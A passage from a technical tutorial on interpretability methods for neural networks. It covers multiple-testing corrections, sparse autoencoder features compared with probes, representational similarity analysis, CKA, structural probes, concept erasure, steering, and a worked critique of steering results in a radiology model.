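which is about 0.003. (Fisher's exact test, the usual choice, also allows for drawing the genes without replacement, but with thousands of genes the answer is nearly the same.) For a single feature and pathway chosen in advance, this would be good evidence. But if researchers test 4,608 features against this pathway, they should expect about 12 matches this strong by luck. If they test one feature against 100 such pathways, it has a 23% chance of matching at least one, assuming the tests are independent.

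The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false matches, often to 5%. For a 5% limit, it sorts the m probabilities from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which the i-th probability is at most 0.05·i/m, and accepts the first i matches. With 100,000 tests, a probability of 0.0026 would pass only if about 5,100 tests had probabilities at least that low. Kendiukhov used Fisher's test with this correction on each feature's top 20 genes, drawing on five databases. About 52% of Geneformer's features and 31% of scGPT's had at least one significant annotation.

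A significant result can still be a poor match. In the example, 15 of the 20 genes lie outside the pathway, so the feature's precision is only 0.25, and the test does not measure recall. Genes in a pathway also tend to be active in the same cells, so a feature can be enriched for the pathway just by tracking which genes rise and fall together, without representing how they affect one another. Kendiukhov looked for knowledge of these effects using experiments that turned down 48 transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. Only three of the 48 produced a response in Geneformer's features that was specific to the factor's known targets. Training the autoencoder on cells from more tissues raised this to five.

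### The best of thousands

The same problem affects F1, accuracy and AUROC whenever researchers pick the best feature for a concept. For example, a test set might contain 20 proteins, 10 with some property and 10 without, and a model might have 10,240 features that are unrelated to the property and each active on a random half of all proteins. Each feature has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of classifying at least 18 of the 20 proteins correctly, so about two of the 10,240 would be expected to do so. Those features would have at least 90% accuracy on these proteins but only about 50% on new ones.

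Scoring the chosen feature on new data removes this bias, but the feature may still respond to something correlated with the concept rather than to the concept itself. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, guarded against both problems. Their model, PolarBERT, estimates the direction of neutrinos from pulses of light recorded by IceCube, a detector buried in Antarctic ice. Some pulses carry an "auxiliary" flag, marking them as more likely to be noise. The researchers used separate events to train the autoencoder, to find candidate features and to confirm them.

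The best feature responds to bright events with few auxiliary pulses. On the confirmation events, it distinguished these from dim events full of auxiliary pulses with an AUROC of 0.91. Among events with similar total light, number of pulses and direction, the AUROC dropped to 0.79. The feature passed, though part of its original score came from these other properties. Most of the 1,024 features in the dictionary matched none of the concepts tested, and several promising candidates failed at this stage.

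### Split, merged and unstable features

An autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations sparsely, so its features may not match an expert's concepts. Suppose that one concept adds (1, 0) to a layer's activations and another adds (0, 1), so that the activations are (1, 1) when both are present. Two separate features can reconstruct this with a strength of 1 each, for a total of 2, while a single feature along the diagonal needs a strength of only √2, or about 1.41. If the concepts often occur together, a sparsity penalty on total strength therefore favours a third feature for the combination. The two original features then stay inactive whenever both concepts are present, which lowers their recall, even though a probe that reads the first activation would detect the first concept every time.

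Features can also split a concept into parts. Simon and Zou found three features for the binding site of kinases, a large family of enzymes, each strongest in a slightly different region. In another cluster, all three features matched a particular kind of beta barrel, a barrel-shaped protein structure, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.79 and 0.61. The two lower-scoring features responded to beta barrels more generally, so they might have scored better against a broader label.

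The features also vary between training runs. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained four autoencoders that differed only in their random seed, and all four reconstructed the activations almost equally well, with an R² of about 0.994. A version of the feature for bright, clean events appeared in every run and passed every validation test in three of them. A feature for auxiliary activity passed in only one, so someone who trained a single autoencoder might have reported it or missed it, depending on the seed. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that similar functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features. A reasonable precaution is to report how many runs contain a matching feature, since a feature's index in one dictionary does not identify it in another.

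Many concepts have no single matching feature. In PolarBERT, as the share of auxiliary pulses rose, average activation fell steadily for 194 features and rose steadily for another 135. Only a few of these features passed the tests individually. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues interpret this as one continuous scale of event quality that the dictionary spreads over many features. Whether a concept has a matching feature also depends on the layer. They found no feature for depth in the detector at the final layer, but one at layer 2 reached an AUROC of 0.99.

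When a concept is spread across several features, researchers can fit a small probe to the k most informative ones. They choose the features on one set of examples and score the probe on another. If the score rises sharply as k goes from one to ten, the dictionary has split the concept into pieces. The k-feature probe needs the same baselines as any other probe.

### Sparse features compared with plain probes

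If researchers already have labels for a concept, they could train a probe instead of using an autoencoder. A probe usually detects the concept better than any single feature because it can combine all the activations and learns from the labels. In PolarBERT, a linear probe predicted large errors in the estimated direction with an AUROC of 0.925, while no single feature passed validation for this. Probes also recovered measures of an event's shape with an R² between 0.46 and 0.65, which no single feature did.

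Giving a classifier all the sparse features at once is a fairer comparison. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025) did this for protein functions in *ProtSAE*, using activations from the 15-billion-parameter version of ESM-2. In the table, Fmax is the highest F1 at any threshold, calculated protein by protein, and AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Input to the classifier | Fmax | AUPR |
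|---|---|---|
| Standard sparse autoencoder | 0.421 | 0.340 |
| TopK sparse autoencoder | 0.444 | 0.379 |
| Original activations (linear probe) | 0.537 | 0.522 |
| ProtSAE | 0.579 | 0.487 |

The ordinary autoencoders did clearly worse than the original activations, so they had lost information about function or made it harder to use. ProtSAE, the new design, did better than the linear probe on one of these measures and worse on the other. It reserves one feature for each concept, trains that feature with labels, and penalizes violations of the Gene Ontology's rules, such as the rule that every member of a subclass also belongs to the parent class. This makes the reserved features more like probes built into an autoencoder. They may be convenient for steering the model, but a match between such a feature and its concept is not evidence that the network already represented the concept separately,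 because training with labels produced the match.

Sparse features can look better than they are if the competing probe is weak. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes a study by Kantamneni and colleagues in which features collected from a whole text seemed to outperform ordinary probes. The advantage shrank once the probes could also combine information from the whole text.

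In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) sorted enzymes into 161 classes using a list of the 64 most active features in each protein. Their classifier was right 78.9% of the time, compared with 57.3% for counting short runs of amino acids and 80.5% for BLASTp, a standard search for similar proteins. Adding how strongly each feature was active raised the classifier's accuracy to 85.6%. The features clearly carry a lot of information about enzymes, but these comparisons don't show whether the autoencoder contributed anything beyond what ESM-C had already learned. Testing that would require running the same classifier on ESM-C's original activations.

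When a concept has good labels, a plain probe is the better default for deciding whether the network encodes it. Sparse features are more useful when researchers want to isolate one component for an intervention, or when they don't know what to look for, because a probe can't find a concept that nobody has named. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues' dictionary contained features that varied smoothly with the direction a neutrino came from, although direction was not among the concepts they set out to match. None of these features passed the selectivity tests, so they remain candidates.

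## Comparing the network's organisation of concepts with the experts'

Matching features to concepts one at a time doesn't test whether the network organises those concepts as experts do. A network could have a separate feature for every kind of bird and still place ducks closer to beetles than to songbirds. To test this, researchers compare distances between concepts in activation space with distances derived from domain knowledge.

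### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists use representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare brain activity with computational models. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe the procedure. For a neural network, it takes four steps:

1. Run examples of each concept through the network and average the activations at one layer, concept by concept.
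2. Measure the distance between every pair of averages. Common choices are ordinary (Euclidean) distance and 1 minus the correlation between the two lists of activations.
3. Make a second table of distances for the same pairs from what experts know, such as similarity ratings or the number of links between two terms in an ontology.
4. Rank the pairs from closest to furthest in each table, and correlate the ranks.

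Comparing ranks is safer than comparing raw distances because two concepts that experts rate as twice as far apart as another pair need not be twice as far apart in the network.

The following example compares real ratings with an invented network. The ratings are people's judgements of how different animals are from one another, which *CoSMoMVPA*, a paper describing software for analysing brain scans, uses as an illustration. To keep the arithmetic easy, the network's averages for monkey, mallard, warbler and ladybird lie on a line at 0, 3, 5 and 9.

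| Pair | Rated difference | Rank | Network distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallard–warbler | 0.39 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Monkey–mallard | 1.05 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Monkey–warbler | 1.10 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Warbler–ladybird | 1.47 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Mallard–ladybird | 1.54 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Monkey–ladybird | 1.68 | 6 | 9 | 6 |

Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and n is the number of pairs. Two pairs differ by one rank, so ρ = 1 − 12/210, or 0.94. The only disagreement is that the network puts the warbler closer to the ladybird than to the monkey.

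Many expert tables contain ties. *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent* (2025), for example, gave a distance of 0 to items with the same type of relation and 1 to all others. Nili and colleagues warn that Spearman's correlation can then favour a crude table over a more detailed and accurate one. They recommend Kendall's τ_A, which compares every pair of distances, subtracts the disagreements from the agreements, and divides by the number of comparisons. In the example, 14 of the 15 comparisons agree, so τ_A is (14 − 1)/15, or 0.87.

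### The permutation test

The usual significance test for a correlation assumes independent data points. The six distances aren't independent, because moving the ladybird changes three of them. A permutation test avoids this problem by shuffling the concepts' names in the network's table and recalculating the correlation each time. The p-value is the share of all arrangements of the names, including the true one, that give a correlation at least as high as the true arrangement does.

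Four names can be assigned to four concepts in only 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. The true assignment gives 0.94 and the next best gives 0.71, so p = 1/24, or about 0.04. This is the lowest p-value possible with four concepts. Testing 12 independent layers this way would give a 40% chance of at least one such result by luck.

A coarse expert table raises the minimum p further. If the ratings recorded only that the mallard and the warbler are both birds, four of the 24 namings would always tie, and p could not fall below 0.17. Five concepts with distinct distances allow 120 namings and a minimum p of 0.008. With many more concepts, researchers sample the namings at random. *Computational neural dynamics of goal-directed visual attention in macaques*, for instance, used 1,000 shuffles.

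### Centred kernel alignment

RSA suits graded relations between a limited number of concepts. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is more convenient when experts describe each example with several quantities, such as a molecule's mass, charge and solubility. Let X be a table with a row for each example and a column for each activation, and Y a table with the same rows and a column for each quantity. After subtracting each column's mean, the linear version that Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, mostly use is

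CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The top line adds up the squared covariances between every activation and every quantity, apart from a constant that cancels.

The general version starts from two tables of similarities between examples, K for the network and L for the experts:

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

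Here n is the number of examples, H is a matrix that subtracts the means, and tr adds up the diagonal entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes the result as the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables. The result ranges from 0 to 1.

Rotating the activations or rescaling them all equally leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others changes it. Kornblith and colleagues chose this property because they proved that a measure unaffected by every reversible linear change would give the same score to any layer with at least as many independent activations as examples. However, CKA depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most, so a relation that the network encodes in small variations barely affects it. The experts' quantities also need a common scale, or the one with the largest numbers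 will dominate the score.

CKA can be well above 0 by chance. With 101 examples, 25 uncorrelated quantities on a common scale and a very large number of random activations, CKA is about √(25/100), or 0.5. Researchers should use the unbiased version or compare the score with scores from shuffled rows.

### Structural probes

Knowledge in the form of a tree, such as an ontology of diseases, calls for a third method. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for the trees that grammarians draw to show which word in a sentence depends on which. Their probe learns a matrix B such that

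‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between i and j in the tree

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the activations for two words. Training minimises the average absolute difference between the two sides. A second probe fits ‖Bhᵢ‖² to the word's depth, meaning its number of links from the top of the tree.

The distance is squared because plain distances can't reproduce a branching tree. Viral, bacterial and fungal pneumonia are each one link from pneumonia and two links from one another. With plain distances, pneumonia would have to be halfway between each pair of them, which is impossible. With squared distances, pneumonia can be at the origin and its three kinds at 1 on three perpendicular axes.

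To score the probe, Hewitt and Manning joined the words using the shortest predicted distances and counted how many links matched the true tree. The probe recovered 77.0% of links from ELMo and 82.5% from BERT, a larger language model. It recovered 59.8% from a version of ELMo with random weights above the input layer, and linking each word to its neighbour recovered 48.9%. The probe could therefore reach most of its ELMo score without trained upper layers, but training them added a substantial 17 points.

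An average can hide a relation the probe misses entirely. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) therefore reports the share of links recovered for each type of grammatical relation. The same breakdown for a medical ontology would show whether a probe recovers "is a kind of" but not "is part of". A structural probe is trained on the tree, so researchers also need to test it on branches left out of training.

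### Concepts that occur together

A model trained on medical notes might place diabetes near kidney disease only because the two often appear in the same note. All three methods could give such a model a good score even if it encoded nothing about why the two diseases are related.

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) used WordNet, a database that records, for example, that an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. Words closer together in WordNet appear near each other in text more often, and this tendency weakens roughly exponentially with the number of links between them. They proved that, for idealised trees, word vectors built from such statistics alone separate broad branches first (plants from animals) and finer ones later (birds from fish). They found the same pattern in vectors learned by word2vec, a simple method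 based on co-occurrence, and in the vectors that the language model Gemma 2B uses to choose its output words.

Earlier work found that the step from a general concept to a more specific one is nearly perpendicular to the general concept's vector, and attributed this to what a model needs to do with its concepts. Nava and Wyart reproduced the pattern using only their fitted decay curve. A tree-shaped arrangement is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything about categories beyond which words appear together. Networks may still learn more than co-occurrence. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) found that transformers relied on co-occurrence early in training, but that their later improvement diverged from it.

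The remedy is to make a third table, of how often each pair of concepts occurs together in the training data, and calculate a partial correlation. If N is the network's table, E the experts' and C the co-occurrence table, then

ρ(N, E | C) = (ρ(N, E) − ρ(N, C) · ρ(E, C)) / √((1 − ρ(N, C)²)(1 − ρ(E, C)²))

Suppose the network's distances correlate 0.60 with the experts' distances and 0.70 with co-occurrence, and the experts' distances correlate 0.65 with co-occurrence. Controlling for co-occurrence lowers the correlation between the network's and the experts' distances from 0.60 to 0.27, so co-occurrence could account for much of the original agreement.

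Similar inputs cause the same problem, since two skin diseases may be close in the network just because their photographs look alike. Researchers can make a fourth table from distances between the raw inputs. To control for both confounds, they rank the entries within each of the four tables, use linear regression to predict the network's ranks and the experts' ranks from those of the two control tables, and correlate the residuals.

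This correction can remove too much, since concepts often occur together because of the relation that experts describe. It can also remove too little if the co-occurrence counts come from data other than the network's training data. Reporting the correlation before and after the correction lets readers see how much the correction changes it.

### Symptoms in online communities

In *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?*, Zhu, Duan and Li (2026) applied RSA to posts from 28 Reddit communities, 17 of them about mental health. Two annotators, one with a background in clinical psychology, marked which of 14 symptoms characterise each community. The distance between two communities was the share of their combined symptoms that only one of them had. For example, depression and anxiety share 4 of their 10 combined symptoms, so their distance is 0.6.

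Zhu and colleagues compared these distances with those in two Qwen3 models that turn text into vectors, both before and after training the models to recognise which community a post came from. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

| Model | 17 mental-health communities | All 28 | All 28, controlling for the mental-health split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, original | 0.541 | 0.703 | 0.567 |
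| 0.6 billion, after training | 0.712 | 0.758 | 0.651 |
| 4 billion, original | 0.628 | 0.735 | 0.609 |
| 4 billion, after training | 0.763 | 0.789 | 0.682 |

The scores for all 28 communities look best but are the least informative. A table that records only whether each pair of communities falls on the same side of the split between mental health and everything else correlates 0.71 with the experts' table. A model that encoded only this split would have scored higher than the smaller original model. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the 17 mental-health communities as the main test. The smaller model's score of 0.541 has a 95% interval of 0.404 to 0.658. This interval reflects only the choice of posts, and a different choice of communities could also change the score.

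Controlling for the topics that people discuss cut the smaller original model's score to 0.42. The size of the scores suggests that this analysis covered all 28 communities without also removing the mental-health split, so part of the 0.42 may still come from that split. The experts' table is also coarse. It lists the same eight symptoms for the addiction and alcoholism communities, which makes the distance between them zero, so a model that correctly separated them would score lower.

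### Fitting a network to human judgements

Researchers often apply a linear transformation to a network's activations before comparing them with people's judgements, to improve the match. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, did this for 20 vision networks, using 4.5 million judgements in which people saw three photographs and picked the odd one out. After fitting, several networks predicted the judgements with close to the highest accuracy possible, given that people disagree with one another. No network was significantly better than all the others.

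Avitan and Golan then generated artificial judgements from one fitted network at a time and checked whether the same procedure would identify that network. Even with 4.2 million judgements for training, it picked the right network less than 80% of the time. With 100,000, it was right less than half the time. Limiting the transformation made the networks easier to tell apart but worse at predicting people's judgements.

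A good score after fitting therefore shows only that a linear transformation of the activations can produce a human-like arrangement. The network may not already have had one, so researchers should also report the score before fitting. The same judgements can't serve as independent evidence if developers have already trained the network to match them.

### Better performance with a less informative representation

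Task performance cannot replace these comparisons. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) trained two small networks on data from a noisy linear rule, one purely linear and one that replaced negative activations with zero. The linear network made smaller errors on new data at almost every training set size, but its hidden layer was less informative.

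"Informative" has a specific meaning here. Umar and Laio's measure builds on information imbalance, which takes each example's nearest neighbour in representation A and looks up its rank among the neighbours in representation B:

Δ(A → B) = 2/(N − 1) × average rank in B

N is the number of examples. A value near 0 means closeness in A predicts closeness in B, and a value near 1 means it doesn't. The nonlinear network's neighbours predicted the linear network's better than the reverse. CKA can't detect this difference because it gives the same score in both directions.

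Umar and Laio attribute the result to the greater expressivity of nonlinear networks. Another possible reason is that the task's answer is a single number, so a linear network can do well while discarding almost everything else about the input. The comparison is between two networks, but an expert table can replace either one. If a network divides pneumonia more finely than an ontology does, closeness in the network will predict closeness in the ontology better than the reverse.

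### Agreement in geometry and use

A high score that survives the controls is evidence that the network's distances at one layer, for the chosen inputs, order the concepts much as experts do. It doesn't show which relations produce the agreement. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of CKA and related measures, which don't identify the features that two representations share. Listing the pairs of concepts with the largest differences in rank shows where the network and the experts disagree most, and repeating the analysis without each concept in turn shows how much the score depends on that concept.

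The score also doesn't show that the network uses the arrangement. The correlation with people's ratings would still be 0.94 if the line on which the four animals lie had no effect on the output, like the pin in the invented chess network. Similarly, a radiology model's directions for related findings could form sensible groups even if the model didn't use that grouping.

In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) also removed the directions that their tree-distance probe had found. This cut a 14-billion-parameter chat model's accuracy by 33.8 percentage points on mathematics problems it had solved, compared with 6.2 points when the same number of random directions were removed. Yet the probe's distances had a correlation of only 0.26 with the true ones, so how closely they matched was a poor guide to the size of the effect. The probe could choose only from the ten directions in which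 activations varied most, and removing directions from this set may damage much more than the model's representation of the tree.

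## Testing use by changing the activations

Dawes and colleagues first described a representation with their tree probe, then experimented on it by removing the directions the probe had found. Testing whether a network uses a concept requires an experiment because the network's encoding of the concept and its output both depend on the same input. The two can match on nearly every example even if the output doesn't depend on the encoding, as in the invented chess network.

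To test whether a model uses the direction a probe has found, researchers keep the input fixed and change the activations partway through the run. Editing the input is less specific. Removing the signs of a pneumothorax (air that has leaked into the space around a lung) from an X-ray changes every trace of the finding in the activations at once. This can show that the model's answer depends on the pneumothorax, but not that it depends on that direction.

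Barez and colleagues distinguish between erasing a concept and swapping it in from another input. Erasing it tests whether the network needs the concept to produce the output, while swapping it in tests whether the concept's encoding is enough, and a network can pass one test but fail the other.

### Concept sensitivity

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). It calculates how the output would respond to a tiny change in the activations without actually making the change:

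1. Collect examples of a concept, such as photographs of stripes, and a set of random examples.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer. Take the vector v of length 1 that is perpendicular to its boundary and points towards the concept.
3. For each input x from a class such as "zebra", calculate the sensitivity S(x) = ∇h(x)·v. Here h is the network's logit for the class (the number it computes before converting to probabilities), and ∇h is its gradient with respect to the layer's activations.
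4. Calculate the TCAV score, which is the share of the class's inputs for which S(x) > 0.
5. Repeat with new random examples, typically 500 times, and test whether the average score differs from 0.5.

In the invented chess network that ignores pins, the gradient of the output (a + b)/2 is (½, ½) for every position. The sensitivity along the pin direction (1, −1) is exactly 0, which is correct. But if the classifier's estimate of that direction is slightly off, say (1, −0.9), the sensitivity is about 0.04 for every position, so the TCAV score is 1. The direction for material, (1, 1), also scores 1, with a sensitivity of 0.71. Because the score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, researchers should report the average sensitivity too.

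The significance test doesn't solve this problem. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, an average of 0.54 over 500 independent runs is already about three standard errors above 0.5.

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. Aneurysms had a relatively high TCAV score for grade 1 (mild), although doctors associate them with a higher grade. The model also often graded mild cases as moderate. A doctor the researchers consulted said she would want to tell the model to give aneurysms less weight for grade 1.

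In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well sensitivities match the effects of real changes. They trained a model on artificial images in which features such as colour or shape predicted the label to varying degrees. They then changed each feature, measured the effect, and compared it with the average sensitivity. The correlation was 0.53. The method failed for features that concerned an object's position in the image.

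In a harder test, a feature was negatively correlated with the label in the training data but positively correlated with it in the images used for the analysis. Sensitivity had the correct sign in 92% of 60 cases, compared with 18% for a method that only correlated the feature with the model's outputs. Sensitivity is therefore much better than correlation at finding what a model relies on, but it only roughly indicates how much the model relies on it.

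This makes TCAV and methods based on it a good choice for screening many concepts, if researchers have access to the gradients. Janizek and colleagues screened thousands of concepts in models that judge skin lesions, and the screen flagged "tattoo" as a reason to predict cancer. The images that most strongly matched it showed purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy. When the researchers drew ink marks on images of skin, the predicted probability of cancer rose in the conditions where the screen had flagged ink. Follow-up tests like this are important because a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. A network that responds to a concept only above some threshold can have a gradient of zero below it.

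### Erasing a concept

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed grammatical information from a language model's activations and measured the effect on its word predictions. The simplest way to erase a concept is to project out a probe's direction w:

h̃ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

Researchers can then fit a new probe and repeat until no linear probe finds the concept. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) lists four things to check: that the model encodes the concept, that removing the concept lowers the model's performance, that removing the same amount of random information lowers it less, and that performance recovers when researchers put the concept back.

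The best direction for reading a concept may be a poor one to remove. In the earlier example, one of the layer's activations is c + n and the other is n, where c is the concept and n is unrelated noise. The direction (1, −1) reads c perfectly, but projecting it out leaves c/2 in each activation.

| Method | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| No change | c + n | n |
| Project out the best probe, (1, −1) | n + c/2 | n + c/2 |
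| Project out the difference of means, (1, 0) | 0 | n |
| LEACE | n + average of c | n |

A second round of probing and projection would remove the rest of c, but it would also remove n, leaving nothing. Projecting out the difference of means works better here but still removes n from the first activation. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) removes only c, because it measures the concept along (1, −1) and subtracts it along (1, 0).

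*LEACE* (2023) derived this method, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) writes it as

h̃ = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(+1/2) (h − μ)

where μ is the average activation vector and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The factor Σ^(+1/2), an inverse square root, rescales the space so that the activations vary equally in every direction. P picks out the direction that varies with the concept, and Σ^(1/2) undoes the rescaling. Afterwards, no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess. Among erasers of this type (a linear map plus a constant), LEACE changes the activations least on average. If researchers know every example's label, an even smaller edit is enough: they subtract the difference between the average for the example's group and the overall average.

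This guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear use. If a concept is present when two activations of ±1 match, the average activations are the same with and without the concept, so LEACE changes nothing and a nonlinear layer can still use it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also notes that equal averages don't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5. For example, if a linear score is 1, 1 and −2 for three cases with the concept and 0 for every case without it, both averages are 0 but the AUROC is 0.67.

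A more serious problem is that erasing one concept can also erase another that is correlated with it. In the invented set of 1,000 X-rays where consolidation usually accompanies pneumonia, suppose a layer's only activation is 1 for pneumonia and 0 otherwise. Erasing consolidation with LEACE would replace this activation with a constant. The model could then no longer diagnose pneumonia, although it had never encoded consolidation separately. If researchers fitted LEACE to the balanced set of 200 images, where the two concepts are uncorrelated, the activation would not change.

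Erasure suits researchers who have good labels and want to know whether a network needs a concept at a given layer, wherever in that layer the concept lies. The method relies on the eraser removing all of the concept and little else.

### Switching off a feature

A more targeted test, which Kendiukhov used on Geneformer, removes one feature of a sparse autoencoder. If zⱼ is the feature's strength and dⱼ its direction in the decoder, then

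h̃ = h − zⱼdⱼ

Subtracting the feature from the original activations is better than replacing them with an edited reconstruction, because the reconstruction would add the autoencoder's errors to the effect. If a feature is rarely zero, researchers can set it to its average on similar inputs instead.

Switching off a feature has no effect on inputs where it is inactive. If a feature is active on 2% of inputs and removing it lowers accuracy on those inputs by 10 percentage points, overall accuracy drops by only 0.2 points. Researchers should measure the effect on inputs where the feature is active, and compare it with the effect of removing other features that are about as strong and as common. The method suits a feature that has already passed tests of selectivity. It can miss the use of a concept that the dictionary has split between several features, because removing one leaves the others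 in place.

### Adding a concept direction

Steering adds a concept direction v to the activations and leaves the rest of the network to respond:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α should make the output change as if the concept were more strongly present, and a negative α should do the reverse. Researchers should add the direction on inputs without the concept and subtract it on inputs that have it. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, describes the strength of the push relative to the usual length of the activations:

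η = ‖αv‖ / average ‖h‖

This makes pushes at different layers comparable, since activation vectors are often much longer in some layers than in others. Starting with a small η is sensible. If the network responds smoothly, doubling a small push should roughly double its effect.

Steering is useful for testing whether an encoding is enough to change the output, and for controlling a model. It assumes that the concept has roughly the same direction for every input and that the network responds to the artificial change as it would to a natural one.

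### Swapping activations between two inputs

When the knowledge is a formula or a rule, researchers can test a more exact prediction. Suppose that a network calculates gravitational forces and appears to encode the distance r between two bodies along a direction v of length 1. For one pair of bodies, G·m₁·m₂ is 4 and r is 2, so the force is 4/2² = 1. For another, G·m₁·m₂ is 12 and r is 1, so the force is 12. Researchers run both inputs, then repeat the first run with its value along v replaced by the value from the second:

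h′ = h₁ + (v·h₂ − v·h₁)v

If v encodes the distance and the network uses it as Newton's law requires, the output should be 4/1² = 4. An output of 12 would suggest that the swap also carried over the masses or the final answer. If the output stays at 1, changing v had no effect on it.

This is called an interchange intervention. It is usually scored by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs for which the output after the swap matches the rule's prediction. For a quantity such as force, researchers must decide in advance how close the output must be to count as a match. They also need a baseline, because an intervention with no effect can score 60% if the rule predicts the same answer before and after the swap for 60 of 100 pairs. A better test uses only pairs for which the swap changes the prediction and the network answers both original inputs correctly.

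Swaps are the best choice when experts can say exactly what the new output should be. Because they use values the network produced, the resulting activations are usually more realistic than those made by adding an arbitrary amount. But swaps require a candidate location for the concept, and one input's distance combined with another's masses may still be unusual for the network.

### Forty-one findings in a radiology model

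The Harrison.Rad 1.5 report covers both encoding and steering in a model with a practical purpose. Mall and colleagues used differences of means to find directions for 17 findings on chest X-rays and 24 on images of bones and joints. On held-out images, the average AUROC was 0.873 for the chest findings and 0.895 for the bone and joint findings. They did not compare these scores with an untrained model or a raw-image baseline, so it is unclear how much of the separation came from training.

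They then steered the model on images that lacked the finding. At strength 1, they added a vector as long as the average activation to every token. They also tried strength 2 and strength −1, which subtracts the vector. They measured the change in the logit for the first piece of the finding's name. They called a direction "bidirectional" if subtracting it lowered the logit and adding it raised the logit at both strengths. This was true of 8 chest findings and 11 of the others. Subtracting lowered the logit for all 41 findings, and they described the 22 that were not bidirectional as "dependable for detection and suppression".

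Their tables suggest a less favourable interpretation. For 21 of the 41 findings, the logit fell at strength 1 whether they added the direction or subtracted it. (The other exception was pneumonia, whose logit rose at strength 1 and fell at strength 2.) The logit for ankylosis, the fusion of a joint, fell by 9.74 when they added its direction and by 9.91 when they subtracted it.

It helps to split each result into two parts. If Δ₊ is the shift from adding the direction and Δ₋ the shift from subtracting it, then

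directional part = (Δ₊ − Δ₋)/2

common part = (Δ₊ + Δ₋)/2

The directional part reverses when the push reverses, as an effect of the concept should. The common part is the same for both pushes.

| Finding | AUROC | Subtract | Add | Directional part | Common part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tissue swelling | 0.907 | −10.07 | +11.41 | 10.74 | 0.67 |
| Fracture | 0.800 | −8.86 | +1.54 | 5.20 | −3.66 |
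| Spondylolisthesis (slipped vertebra) | 0.903 | −9.56 | −0.73 | 4.42 | −5.15 |
| Pacemaker | 0.956 | −2.18 | +5.86 | 4.02 | 1.84 |
| Ankylosis | 0.915 | −9.91 | −9.74 | 0.09 | −9.83 |
| Loose body in a joint | 0.999 | −3.89 | −3.75 | 0.07 | −3.82 |
| Atelectasis (partial lung collapse) | 0.785 | −4.44 | −7.44 | −1.50 | −5.94 |

The common part is negative for 35 of the 41 findings, which looks like general disruption. The model's context makes radiological terms likely, and a large change to the activations in almost any direction could disrupt the effect of that context and lower the terms' logits. If so, every finding would pass the test for suppression, whether or not the model used that finding's direction. The images also lacked the findings, so there was nothing to suppress.

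The results of stronger pushes support the same conclusion. Doubling the strength from 1 to 2 changed the shift by less than 0.5 for every bone and joint finding. A push of strength 1 at right angles to a typical activation turns it by 45 degrees, and one of strength 2 turns it by 63 degrees. The later layers were probably already responding more to the size of the push than to the image.

The network may still use a direction even if adding and subtracting it both lower the logit. Spondylolisthesis has a larger directional part than the pacemaker, and disruption may have outweighed the benefit of adding the direction. For five findings, including atelectasis and pleural effusion, adding the direction lowered the logit more than subtracting it did, which is the opposite of what a concept direction should do.

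A high AUROC did not guarantee an effect. The direction for loose bodies separated images almost perfectly, but its directional part was only 0.07. Fracture had the lowest AUROC of the bone and joint findings, but its directional part was 5.20.

The way Mall and colleagues measured the output adds to the uncertainty. The first piece of "joint effusion" is probably "joint", which also begins "joint replacement" and "joint space narrowing". A word's logit can also fall while the word becomes more likely, if the logits of the other words fall further. The difference between the logits for "yes" and "no" after a question about the finding, or a radiologist's reading of the generated reports, would be easier to interpret. Mall and colleagues advise checking the 22 weaker directions against generated text before using them to induce a finding.

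### Random directions as a control

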